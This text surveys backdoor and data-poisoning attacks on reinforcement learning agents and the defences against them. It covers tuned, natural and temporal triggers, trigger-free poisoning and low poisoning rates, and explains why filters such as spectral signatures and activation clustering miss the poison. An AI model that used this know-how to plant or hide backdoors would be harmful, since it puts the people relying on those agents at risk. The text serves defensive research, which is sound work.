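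These tests don't measure how detectable BadRL is, because Cui and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate, and no run of Neural Cleanse on a clean agent for comparison. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoors in DRL* that Neural Cleanse had already failed on TrojDRL, whose patch is fixed, so its failure on BadRL doesn't show that tailoring the trigger helped. The result for Bharti and colleagues' defence is more informative, since that defence does work against TrojDRL, but it neutralises triggers rather than flagging them. The further claim, that a defender who inspects observations occasionally is less likely to come across a rare poisoned one, is reasonable but supported only by argument.

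It is also doubtful that BadRL's trigger depends on the state. Cui and colleagues write that the attack generates distinct patterns for the states it targets, but their published algorithm takes a single pattern as input and adds it to every state it poisons. The tuning step optimises one pattern over all the targeted states, and the appendix gives one location for the Breakout trigger. BadRL therefore appears to use a fixed pattern tuned to a certain class of states. If so, its results are evidence about sparse poisoning and tuned patterns, and only weak evidence about triggers that change from frame to frame.

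BadRL may also leave traces that Cui and colleagues did not look for. As with TrojDRL, a range test with a lower limit of 0 would flag the penalties in Breakout, which make up about half of the poisoned rows. A defender with a trusted simulator could also use the ranking by attack value, computing how much a wrong action in each stored state would reduce the agent's return and inspecting the rows with the largest reductions first. This would focus the search on the rows where BadRL puts all of its poison, but nobody appears to have tested it.

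### Three assumptions that can fail

Many detectors make at least one of these assumptions:

1. **One pattern works everywhere.** If so, a defender can search for a single pattern that changes the policy's action in many different states. A state-dependent trigger breaks this assumption, because no single pattern works in all of them.
2. **Triggers lie outside normal data.** If so, a defender can learn what ordinary observations look like and flag the rest. An in-distribution trigger breaks this assumption, because ordinary observations include it.
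3. **Poisoned samples look alike inside the network.** If so, a defender can compare the network's internal activations and look for a separate group. Triggers that vary could scatter that group, and natural ones could blend into the clean samples.

The last assumption may be the most reliable, because the policy has to detect the trigger and output the same target action however much the pattern varies. Its later layers may therefore represent triggered states similarly even when the pixels have nothing in common.

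Defenders of image classifiers met these problems earlier. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defense, depends on one small pattern working on every image. Ashcraft and colleagues report that it had some early success but later did poorly against several new attacks. One combined a backdoor with an adversarial disturbance of the input. Others passed the backdoor on through transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a trained network to a new task. In 2020 and 2021, researchers also built attacks whose pattern differs from image to image, and later detectors relied more on what happens inside the network.

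The history of backdoors in classifiers may not carry over to agents, partly because an agent's policy and training data change together. Cui and colleagues tried a version of BadRL that tunes the trigger as one would for a fully trained classifier. In Pong and Q*bert, the agent took the target action in every triggered state, but in Breakout it did so in only 0.4% of them. They attribute the failures to the policy changing during training, which leaves the tuned trigger out of date.

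An agent's run spans many frames, so a trigger that fails in one frame may work in the next. An attacker can therefore use a less reliable pattern than they would need against a classifier.

### Triggers that the environment can produce

Ashcraft and Karra trained their lava-crossing agent for 40 million frames. Without the trigger, a cross made of lava squares, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes. When it saw the cross, it walked into one of those squares in 94 of 100. They also planted a backdoor in one of the pursuers in a game where several must surround a moving target. That pursuer learned to stop one step short of completing the capture, so the trigger was a position that arises whenever the team plays well.

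Ashcraft and Karra hypothesize that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods usually look for anomalies. They did not test this with a detector.

The 2025 paper by Ashcraft and colleagues provides four environments for studying such backdoors. In LavaWorld, the trigger adds a constant to every number in the observation or multiplies them all, which the game itself could never do. The other three triggers are natural:

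- **Randomized LavaWorld** scatters ten lava squares over a grid at random. The main trigger is five squares that happen to form a plus sign.
- **Colorful Memory** shows the agent an object, sends it down a corridor, and rewards it for choosing the same object at the far end. The walls take random colours, and the trigger is a particular sequence of colours on certain squares. The backdoored agent then picks the wrong object.
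- **Modified Safety Gymnasium** has a three-wheeled robot drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks wander about. When two blocks hold set positions around the robot, it heads for the red circle.

The table shows how many training runs succeeded. A run counted as a success if the agent performed the required behaviour in at least 95% of test episodes.

| Environment | Clean agents that learned the task | Backdoored agents that learned the backdoor |
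|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92.2%) | 242 of 450 (53.8%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50.0%) | 242 of 360 (67.2%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that natural triggers can be harder to learn, but the results are mixed. The robot learned its natural trigger almost every time, while the unnatural trigger in LavaWorld failed in nearly half of the runs. A success rate of 13.4% is a much bigger problem for an attacker who gets a single attempt at poisoning somebody else's training than for a dishonest vendor, who can train seven or eight agents and sell the one that works.

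A natural trigger can also reveal the backdoor by appearing during testing. In Colorful Memory, each wall square takes one of six colours. One version of the trigger uses three squares, which allows $6^3 = 216$ patterns, so a tester who ran 1,000 episodes would see the trigger four or five times. The agent would fail in those episodes for no obvious reason, but a success rate of 99.5% is unlikely to alarm anyone. Another version uses nine squares, which allows $6^9$, or about 10 million, patterns, so the tester would almost certainly never see the trigger.

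A tester is more likely to discover a backdoor if patterns resembling the trigger also activate it. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their backdoored agents often misbehaved without the trigger, particularly when the walls resembled it. If an agent responds to the nine-square pattern even when up to two squares are wrong, 946 patterns activate the backdoor instead of one, and a tester would encounter one of them about once in 10,650 episodes.

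Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these misfires by training the agent to behave normally in front of near-miss patterns. This hides the backdoor from a tester but probably exposes it to anyone who can read the training record. Of the ten training environments running in parallel, two contained the exact trigger and four contained slight variations of it, so six had nearly the same wall colours even though the colours were supposed to be random.

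The robot's trigger looks natural in any single observation but not over time. Wandering blocks can easily end up on either side of the robot, but they are unlikely to keep the same distance and angle as it drives. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that the full series of observations would almost certainly fall outside the normal data. A detector that checks each observation separately would detect nothing unusual, while one that compares successive observations might detect that two laser readings barely change. Whether a trigger counts as in-distribution can therefore depend on how many steps the detector considers.

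### Triggers spread over time

The attack in *BACKDOORL* uses only an opponent's moves as its trigger, so the attacker never has to alter the victim's observations. The attacker trains one agent to win and another to lose as fast as possible, then records games in which the victim plays as the winning agent until the opponent performs the trigger, and as the losing agent after that. A single network then learns to imitate these games. The network has memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent returns to normal play. Because that memory fades, the losing agent has to lose quickly. It needed 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose than an agent that did nothing.

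The attack reduced the victim's share of wins in all four games tested. The share fell from 49.9% to 23.8% in a race between two four-legged robots, from 49.9% to 17.0% in a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, and from 28.1% to 10.9% in sumo. In a humanoid race it fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, but mostly because 69% of the games ended in a tie.

The attacker has to balance the backdoor's strength against its visibility. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games when the trigger was five steps of standing still, and 5.0% when it was 100 steps. The victim also won less often as the amount of poison increased, from 44.2% with the trigger in 10% of the recorded games to 26.0% with it in 40%. These poisoning rates are thousands of times higher than BadRL's, and an auditor could hardly miss that many games in which a competent player suddenly tries to lose. In the setting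 that *BACKDOORL* assumes, however, the attacker trains the policy and the user never sees the recordings.

*BACKDOORL* reports that human observers could not spot the trigger, but it tested no detector. A detector would need data on how long normal opponents stand still, since each frame of a motionless robot looks ordinary.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use no fixed sequence at all. Their trigger is a set of conditions on successive observations. One of their examples is

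$$d_1 - d_2 < 20 \quad \text{and} \quad d_3 - d_2 > 10,$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are three consecutive values. Endlessly many sequences satisfy the conditions, so the attacker can use a different one each time, and none of the values needs to be unusual.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the agent assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud data centre. A malicious customer could activate the backdoor by submitting jobs of suitable sizes. During training, the attacker edits some of the incoming data to meet the trigger's conditions and then replaces each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ for up to ten steps, so the agent learns to make bad assignments. The researchers report that the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average and that the agent kept 97.8% of its normal performance. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so the altered ones pass a range test, but recomputing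 the rewards from the jobs would expose the change.

This kind of trigger must be rare as well as ordinary-looking. Job lengths in the simulation vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 20. If consecutive jobs are independent, the example above would hold for about one in five sets of three jobs, and the backdoor would fire too often. The attacker therefore needs tighter conditions or more of them. Another example in the paper links four values and requires, among other things, that the second exceed the third by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, tighter conditions make a run of poisoned jobs stand out more to a defender who compares each job with the ones before it.

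### Printed patches on a real robot

DGBA, an attack on a wheeled robot by Huang and colleagues, varies the trigger for a different reason. The robot steers by a camera and a laser distance sensor, but the attacker can alter only what the camera sees. The same patch on the floor therefore reaches the policy with different laser readings each time, which Huang and colleagues argue makes a single fixed patch unreliable.

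One attack trains a diffusion model, a network that makes images by gradually removing noise, to generate patches suited to the current camera image. The policy learns to respond to many of these patches, while the generator learns to produce patches that push the policy towards the target behaviour. Replacing the generator with a single fixed patch cut the attack's success rate on the real robot from 83.5% to 43.4%. BadRL reached 57.0% under the same conditions.

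The trigger is state-dependent during training but fixed in deployment, because the attacker samples one patch from the generator, prints it and puts it on the floor, where it can't change as the robot approaches. A defender who screens the training data therefore has to detect a different patch in every poisoned frame, while one who monitors the running robot has to detect a single fixed patch. A second attack could use a different patch, so a list of known patches would offer little protection.

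Huang and colleagues report no test of DGBA against a detector, but some of its features might make it easier to detect. The attacker poisons 5% of the training steps, over a thousand times BadRL's share. The training patches vary in colour, but they all cover the same square of 16 by 16 pixels near the bottom of the image. A defender could compare that square with the rest of the floor, or look for abrupt changes in it between frames.

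### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker does not always need a trigger. *Execute Order 66* (2022) describes poisoning that makes an agent misbehave only in target states, which the attacker chooses in advance and does not alter. The attacker slightly changes a few of the agent's training observations and does not modify the policy or the reward function.

In gradient alignment, the attacker calculates how the network's parameters would have to change to produce the wrong action in the target state. The attacker then adjusts the chosen training observations until learning from them pushes the parameters in roughly that direction. Under certain conditions, ordinary training on those observations will teach the agent to take the wrong action in that state.

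All the methods for finding triggers fail here, because the attacker adds nothing to the observation when the agent misbehaves. The poisoned observations need not resemble the target state or share a pattern with each other. A defender could still find the mistake by testing the policy in the target state, but would have to guess which state that is. The attacker gives up flexibility for this stealth, since the agent misbehaves only if it reaches the target state and the attacker cannot make it misbehave on demand.

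### What variation costs the attacker

A truly state-dependent trigger is difficult to use. The attacker has to read the current observation, compute the matching pattern and insert it before the agent acts, which normally means running software between the sensor and the policy. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most systems, even when the pattern is fixed. An attacker who has it may not need a backdoor, and a security team could find the software. BadRL also requires the attacker to estimate the attack value of each state while the agent is running.

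A fixed patch is the same in every example, but a varying trigger requires the policy to learn a rule, which may take more poisoned data and produce more misfires. The Colorful Memory agents show how easily a policy learns a rule that is too broad. But DGBA shows that varying the trigger can also make a backdoor more reliable, at least when the attacker can't control the whole observation.

A defender searching for the trigger might even have an easier time if the policy responds to a whole family of patches rather than one exact pattern, because finding any of them would reveal the backdoor. Huang and colleagues did not run such a search on their robot's policy, so it remains unknown whether the extra triggers would make up for the larger range of patterns to try.

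## Screening the training data when few samples are poisoned

A defender who has the training data but does not know the trigger can try to pick out poisoned samples by how a network represents them. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two filters developed for image classifiers, work this way. Both depend on the network representing poisoned samples similarly.

The filters suit offline learning best, because the defender can delete suspicious rows and retrain on the rest without going back to a possibly poisoned environment.

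### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier may give the label "bird" both to real birds and to planes that carry the trigger, but different neurons usually lead it to that answer. Activation clustering tries to separate the two groups. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, describes its core as recording activations, compressing them and clustering them. With training and removal added, the steps are:

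1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run the training samples through it and record the activity of the last hidden layer, which gives one list of numbers per sample.
3. Compress each list to a few numbers, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Split the samples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
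5. Decide whether one cluster is poison. If so, delete it and retrain.

The last step needs a rule, because k-means returns two clusters even when all the data are clean. One rule is to flag a cluster that is unusually small. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a sample lies at an average distance $a$ from its own cluster and $b$ from the other one, its score is

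$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The silhouette score measures how well data separate into clusters. For each point it is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the point's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75. If the suspect data split into two clusters and average 0.75, while comparable clean data average only 0.2, the second cluster is probably poison.

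### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. Their method handles each class separately:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the vector $R(x_i)$ with which one of the later layers represents each sample $x_i$, and subtract the average vector $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most.
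4. Give each sample the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$, which is large when the sample lies far out along $v$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects, and retrain from scratch.

The defender therefore has to guess how many samples might be poisoned, and will discard some clean data if the guess is too high or leave poisoned samples in the training set if it is too low.

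Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images to one class, each mislabelled and bearing a small mark. In their main results, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images. The filter left at most 7 poisoned images when 500 had been added, and at most 57 when 250 had been added. After retraining, marked images fooled the network at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

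The 57 poisoned samples that the filter missed came from the weakest backdoor, which worked only 74% of the time. The filter depends on the network having learned the trigger, because training makes the trigger stand out. It found nothing when applied directly to the pixels.

### What replaces the class label

An agent's training data have no class labels, so the obvious alternative is to group samples by their stored action. In Breakout, this gives four groups. If an attacker rewards one target action, all the rewarded poisoned samples fall in the same group.

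Grouping training data by class helps a defender because poisoned samples make up a larger share of the target class than of the whole dataset. The 250 marked images in CIFAR-10 were 5% of their class but only about 0.5% of the dataset. Grouping by action helps less because there are fewer actions than classes. If the four actions in Breakout are equally common, TrojDRL's poison makes up 10,000 of the 20 million rows in the target action's group, or 0.05%, compared with 0.025% overall.

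Robots and vehicles often have continuous actions, such as how hard to brake. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) splits its driving data into acceleration and deceleration, which is a coarse division, since each half contains many different traffic situations.

Variety within a group could hide poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class, and the filter still left at most six poisoned images in any run. That is encouraging, but the situations in which a Breakout player should stand still probably differ more than cats and dogs do.

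### How low poisoning rates weaken the signal

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which their method is sure to separate clean from poisoned samples. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of clean and poisoned samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

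When it holds, the defender can set a threshold along the main direction with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples within it.

| Poisoning rate | Squared distance required, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ | Distance required, in multiples of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 120 | 11 |
| 1% | 600 | 24 |
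| 0.025% (TrojDRL) | 24,000 | 155 |
| 0.003% (BadRL) | 200,000 | 447 |

The condition is sufficient for the filter to work, but not necessary. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so real data may separate at much shorter distances than the condition requires.

Still, the difficulty at low rates is real. Poison attracts the main direction by adding variance along the line between the two averages, and the amount it adds is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$. Suppose that the clean representations in Breakout vary most with the ball's position, with a variance of 1, and that the poisoned ones lie 10 units away in a direction where clean samples vary little. At a 10% rate the poison adds

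$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 9,$$

so the main direction points towards the poison. At 0.003% it adds only 0.003, and the main direction still follows the ball. The poisoned samples are as far from the clean ones as before, and a defender who knew the right direction could pick out every one. The filter misses them because it searches in the direction of greatest variance.

### Inspecting samples by hand

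A reviewer could instead look through a random sample of training steps. If a share $p$ of the steps is poisoned, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Poisoning rate | Steps to inspect | Time at five seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 2.5 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | about 5 minutes |
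| 0.025% | about 12,000 | about 17 hours |
| 0.003% | about 100,000 | about 139 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned step. A reviewer who recognises only half of them must check about twice as many steps, and checking more steps does not help a reviewer who cannot tell poisoned steps from clean ones.

An automatic filter can examine every row, but it also flags some clean rows by mistake. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned rows and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of a million rows, if 10% are poisoned, it flags 99,000 poisoned rows and 9,000 clean ones. If only 0.003% are poisoned, it flags about 30 poisoned rows and about 10,000 clean ones.

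The second result is excellent for someone who only wants a safe agent, since deleting 1% of the data usually does little harm. But it is close to useless for proving that a supplier tampered with the data, because more than 99% of the flagged rows are clean.

### The rate and the number of poisoned samples

The number of randomly chosen steps a reviewer needs to inspect depends only on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.003%, the reviewer needs to inspect 100,000 steps, whether the full record has one million steps or 80 million.

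For spectral signatures, the number of poisoned samples matters as well. Tran and colleagues prove a version of their result for finite datasets, with a constant of 10 in place of 6. It requires at least on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$ samples, where $d$ is the length of the representation vector and $n$ the number of samples. Since $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of samples that are poisoned, the result requires at least on the order of $d \log n$ poisoned samples.

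For a layer of 256 neurons and a million rows, $d \log n$ is about 3,500, ignoring a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. A 10% poisoning rate gives 100,000 poisoned rows, which is plenty, but a 0.003% rate gives only 30. The same 0.003% rate would give 2,400 poisoned rows in a record of 80 million steps. The larger record lets the defender estimate the main direction more accurately, but it does not increase the poison's influence on that direction, which depends on the rate.

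### BAFFLE: failure at a 10% rate

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, tested both filters on poisoned offline datasets. The attacker can edit the dataset but has no access to the environment or to the victim's training. An attack then has to find actions that are truly harmful, and a search for low rewards in the data won't do, because the data usually come from a fairly competent policy. BAFFLE works as follows:

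1. The attacker trains an agent on the dataset to earn as little as possible.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the rows at random and asks the bad agent what it would do in each.
3. The attacker replaces the stored action with the bad one, adds the trigger to the observation, and sets the reward to a value higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data.

In three of the four test tasks, a simulated robot (Hopper, Half-Cheetah or Walker2D) has to move forward as fast as possible, and the trigger is three sensor readings set to their median values. In the fourth task, Carla-Lane, a car has to stay in its lane, and the trigger is a white patch in the corner of the camera image. The four datasets contain between 100,000 and 2 million rows, so the attacker altered between 10,000 and 200,000 rows.

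Gong and colleagues trained agents on each dataset with nine learning algorithms. Performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, average performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor.

Activation clustering reduced each sample's activations to three numbers and flagged any cluster with less than 35% of the samples. Spectral signatures removed 1.2 times as many rows as the attacker had poisoned, though a real defender would not know how many rows were poisoned. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are poisoned, and F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

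| Task and filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, activation clustering | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 |
| Hopper, spectral signatures | 9.3% | 10.6% | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah, activation clustering | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| Half-Cheetah, spectral signatures | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.08 |
| Walker2D, activation clustering | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 |
| Walker2D, spectral signatures | 19.0% | 30.5% | 0.22 |
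| Carla-Lane, activation clustering | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 |

In Carla-Lane, the F1 score averaged over both filters was 0.34. Flagging rows at random would give a precision of 10%, because 10% of the rows were poisoned, so the filters did no better than chance in Hopper and Half-Cheetah.

The averages are only rough. The spectral filter removes 1.2 rows for every poisoned row in the data, so its recall should be 1.2 times its precision. But for one algorithm in Walker2D, the paper reports a recall of 62.0%, about 2.5 times the precision of 24.5%.

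They also hide large differences between learning algorithms. One of the nine, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. With a CQL agent in Carla-Lane, activation clustering found every poisoned row and flagged no clean ones, but it found no poisoned rows with three other algorithms on the same poisoned task. With a CQL agent in Walker2D, activation clustering had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 70.0%.

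A defender can screen the data with one network and deploy another. For example, they could train several agents with different algorithms, screen the data with each, and train the final agent on what is left. Gong and colleagues did not try this. It would not have solved the problem in Half-Cheetah, where activation clustering caught less than half of the poisoned data with every algorithm, and none of it with CQL.

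The filter of Tran and colleagues worked well on images at the same 10% rate, so rarity can't explain these failures. One likely reason is that BAFFLE has no single target action. Each poisoned row trains the agent to take whatever action is bad in that state, so the network can learn the backdoor without representing all triggered states the same way. The robots' trigger also consists of ordinary sensor values. Gong and colleagues suggest that the filters did better in Carla-Lane because a white patch differs sharply from the surrounding pixels.

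Another reason is that clean data from an agent may already fall into clusters. A running robot alternates between having a foot on the ground and being in the air, and k-means may separate those two phases instead of separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

### Stop-and-Go: triggers chosen to look normal

In *Stop-and-Go*, 21 simulated vehicles drive around a 230-metre ring road. Human drivers on such a road tend to produce waves of braking and accelerating, and one self-driving car learns to smooth them out. The trigger is a combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. A malicious driver in front can create this combination. In one attack, the self-driving car accelerates into the vehicle ahead when its own speed is about 4 metres per second, the other vehicle's is about 2, and the gap is about 2.4 metres. The attack caused a crash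 in all 20 simulations that Wang and colleagues ran with different starting conditions.

The triggers were chosen to lie close to genuine data, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the average, allowing for the spread and correlation of the data. A distance of 26.98 enclosed 99% of genuine samples. The centre of the crash trigger lay at 8.8, and that of another trigger, which causes congestion, at 15.48. A filter that flagged the most distant 1% of samples would have missed both centres.

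Wang and colleagues then tested both filters on 80,000 genuine and 800 trigger samples. Along the main direction, the trigger samples lay inside the range of the genuine ones. Activation clustering did not separate them either. Two clusters fitted the genuine data almost as well as the poisoned data, with silhouette scores of 0.74 and 0.75. A defender who took a score that high as evidence of poisoning would also have flagged the clean data.

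About 1% of the samples were poisoned, a tenth of the share in BAFFLE, so rarity may have contributed. The design of the trigger probably mattered too. The trigger consists of ordinary speeds and distances, and the backdoored car responds with mild acceleration, which it also uses in normal driving. The network therefore doesn't have to represent triggered states very differently from others.

Improta describes an extension of spectral signatures for program code that uses several main directions instead of one, because the poison's signal may be spread across them. The same change might be necessary for an agent with many bad actions, but Stop-and-Go examined only the top direction. In Improta's own tests, on programs that generate code, neither filter could isolate poison that contained no trigger. These filters might also fail against the trigger-free attack on agents in *Execute Order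 66*.

The experiments in which filters failed on agents used poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. The arithmetic gives good reason to expect worse results at 0.003%, but none of these experiments used rates as low as those of TrojDRL or BadRL.

### CS-GBA: half the poison, in better places

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, poison 5% of an offline dataset, compared with BAFFLE's 10%. They choose rows with a large temporal-difference error,

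$$\left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right|,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The error is the gap between the estimated value of an action and the value suggested by its actual reward and next state. Rows with large errors change the value estimates most during training.

In each chosen row, the attacker sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a high but legitimate value. The attacker then shifts the stored action slightly in the direction that lowers its estimated value, and gives it a high reward. Keeping the shift small matters because CQL and similar algorithms avoid actions unlike those in the data.

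Zhao and colleagues compared the rows they chose with randomly chosen rows at the same 5% rate. They attacked a CQL agent, with the trigger appearing every ten steps.

| Task | Normal return, random rows | Normal return, chosen rows | Return under attack, random rows | Return under attack, chosen rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,485 | 3,430 | 2,972 | 452 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,796 | 4,726 | 3,310 | 2,873 |
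| Hopper | 1,989 | 1,941 | 1,031 | 33 |

The rate and the number of poisoned rows are the same in both cases, so neither predicts the harm on its own. The advantage varies, though. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps in Walker2D, the returns were 3,290 and 3,166. More poison can also make the attack easier to detect. At 10%, the Hopper agent's normal return fell from 1,941 to 937, a drop that a performance test could reveal.

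Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy and say it gets past defences, but they did not test it against any detector. The defences they refer to are the learning algorithms themselves (CQL and two others), which limit unfamiliar actions but do not flag poisoned rows.

The trigger may be easy to find. Zhao and colleagues deliberately alter a reading that normally moves together with others, and they acknowledge that the resulting combination is rare. Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The attacker sets the first to 1.645, its 95th percentile if the readings are normally distributed, while the second is 0. A range test would not flag either value. But when the second reading is 0, the first should be near 0 as well, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. The altered value is 3.8 of these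 standard deviations from 0. The Mahalanobis distance, which Wang and colleagues used to hide their triggers, would reflect this mismatch.

### Checking stored rewards and transitions

Both offline attacks keep their false rewards within the normal range, so a defender would have to recompute the rewards to find the false ones. In Half-Cheetah, the reward depends largely on how far the robot moves forward, which the defender can estimate from the stored readings.

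If the defender does not know the reward formula, they can train a model to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state, and flag rows with large prediction errors. The defender should train this model on rows they trust. Otherwise, when 10% of the rows link the trigger to a high reward, the model may learn that link and predict the false rewards accurately.

Some checks that need less computation look for traces of how attackers edit the data. BAFFLE gives every poisoned row the same reward and, in the robot tasks, apparently the same three sensor values. In Half-Cheetah, about 100,000 rows would share these values, which almost never happens with continuous measurements, so counting repeated values should reveal them. An attacker could avoid this by varying the numbers slightly. Gong and colleagues found that adding random noise to the trigger when activating the backdoor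 barely weakened it, though they did not add such noise during training.

CS-GBA edits the state in a chosen row but leaves the stored next states unchanged. In many datasets, the next state in one row should equal the state in the following row, so comparing the two exposes the edit unless the attacker changes both. The papers on BAFFLE and CS-GBA report no test of any of these checks, so the checks' recall and false positive rates remain unknown.

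Gong and colleagues also recommend that a dataset's owner publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so users can confirm that they have the original. A hash doesn't help if the owner is the attacker, or if someone poisoned the data before the owner computed the hash.

Recent work on offline attacks still relies on defences designed for other problems. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a pattern of movements by several vehicles as the trigger, and argues that most existing defences don't apply because they are built for static triggers. Smoothing the recorded trajectories helped somewhat, especially when the target action was sudden braking.

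*UBA-ORL* (2026) describes an attacker who only contributes trajectories to a dataset pooled from many sources. It proposes no dedicated defence and lists the lack of one as a main limitation. Against this kind of attacker, a defender could group the data by contributor. If someone supplies 1% of the rows and poisons a tenth of them, the poisoned rows make up 0.1% of the whole dataset but 10% of that contributor's data.

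### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

A defender can also train in a way that limits the effect of any poison that remains in the data. One method, DP-SGD, restricts how far unusual samples can move the network's parameters and adds random noise to each update. DP-SGD did not meaningfully prevent crashes in the multi-vehicle driving study.

Certified training methods, such as COPA, aim to guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoning. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker can make up to $r$ changes to a clean dataset, each adding, deleting or altering a whole trajectory or a single transition. A certificate guarantees that no set of $r$ changes can alter a decision, or lower the return beyond a stated limit.

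Voting is a simple way to obtain such a guarantee. Suppose a defender divides 1,000 trajectories into 50 fixed groups of 20, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. In one state, 32 policies vote to brake and 18 to accelerate. An attacker who alters one trajectory can affect only one policy, so at most one vote changes. If the attacker alters six trajectories in any way, braking still wins by at least 26 to 24. The vote does not show the defender which trajectories were poisoned. Each policy will also probably perform worse than one trained on all 1,000 trajectories, because it learns from only 20.

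The guarantee depends on how many trajectories are altered, regardless of how many rows change in each. The Half-Cheetah dataset has a million rows, in trajectories of about 1,000 steps. BAFFLE picks rows at random, so it poisons about 100 rows in every trajectory and can corrupt all 50 policies. An attacker who poisons only 30 rows, or 0.003% of the data, can spread them over 30 trajectories and exceed the limit of six. Voting by trajectory therefore protects against a contributor who uploads a few bad trajectories, but much less against someone who can edit the whole dataset.

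## Searching a trained policy for its trigger

A defender who has no training data to filter, such as a buyer, can still experiment on the policy. In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches for an input, or a sequence of inputs, that makes the policy misbehave. The defender can do this before deploying the agent, and can use any such inputs to retrain it.

### Neural Cleanse and the need for labels

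Neural Cleanse, designed for image classifiers, starts from a set of ordinary images and a suspected target label $y$. It looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that make the classifier answer $y$ for as many images as possible while covering few pixels:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(y,\ f((1-m)\circ x + m\circ\Delta)\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large masks. The defender repeats the search for every label. Making a classifier label any image "bird" normally takes a large mask, but a few pixels are enough if the network has a backdoor for "bird". The defender therefore flags a label whose mask is unusually small.

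To decide what counts as unusual, defenders often use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. The anomaly index of a value $v$ is

$$\frac{|v-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Suppose the masks for five labels cover 60, 64, 58, 66 and 9 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 4, so the smallest mask has an index of 8.6, while the others have at most 1.

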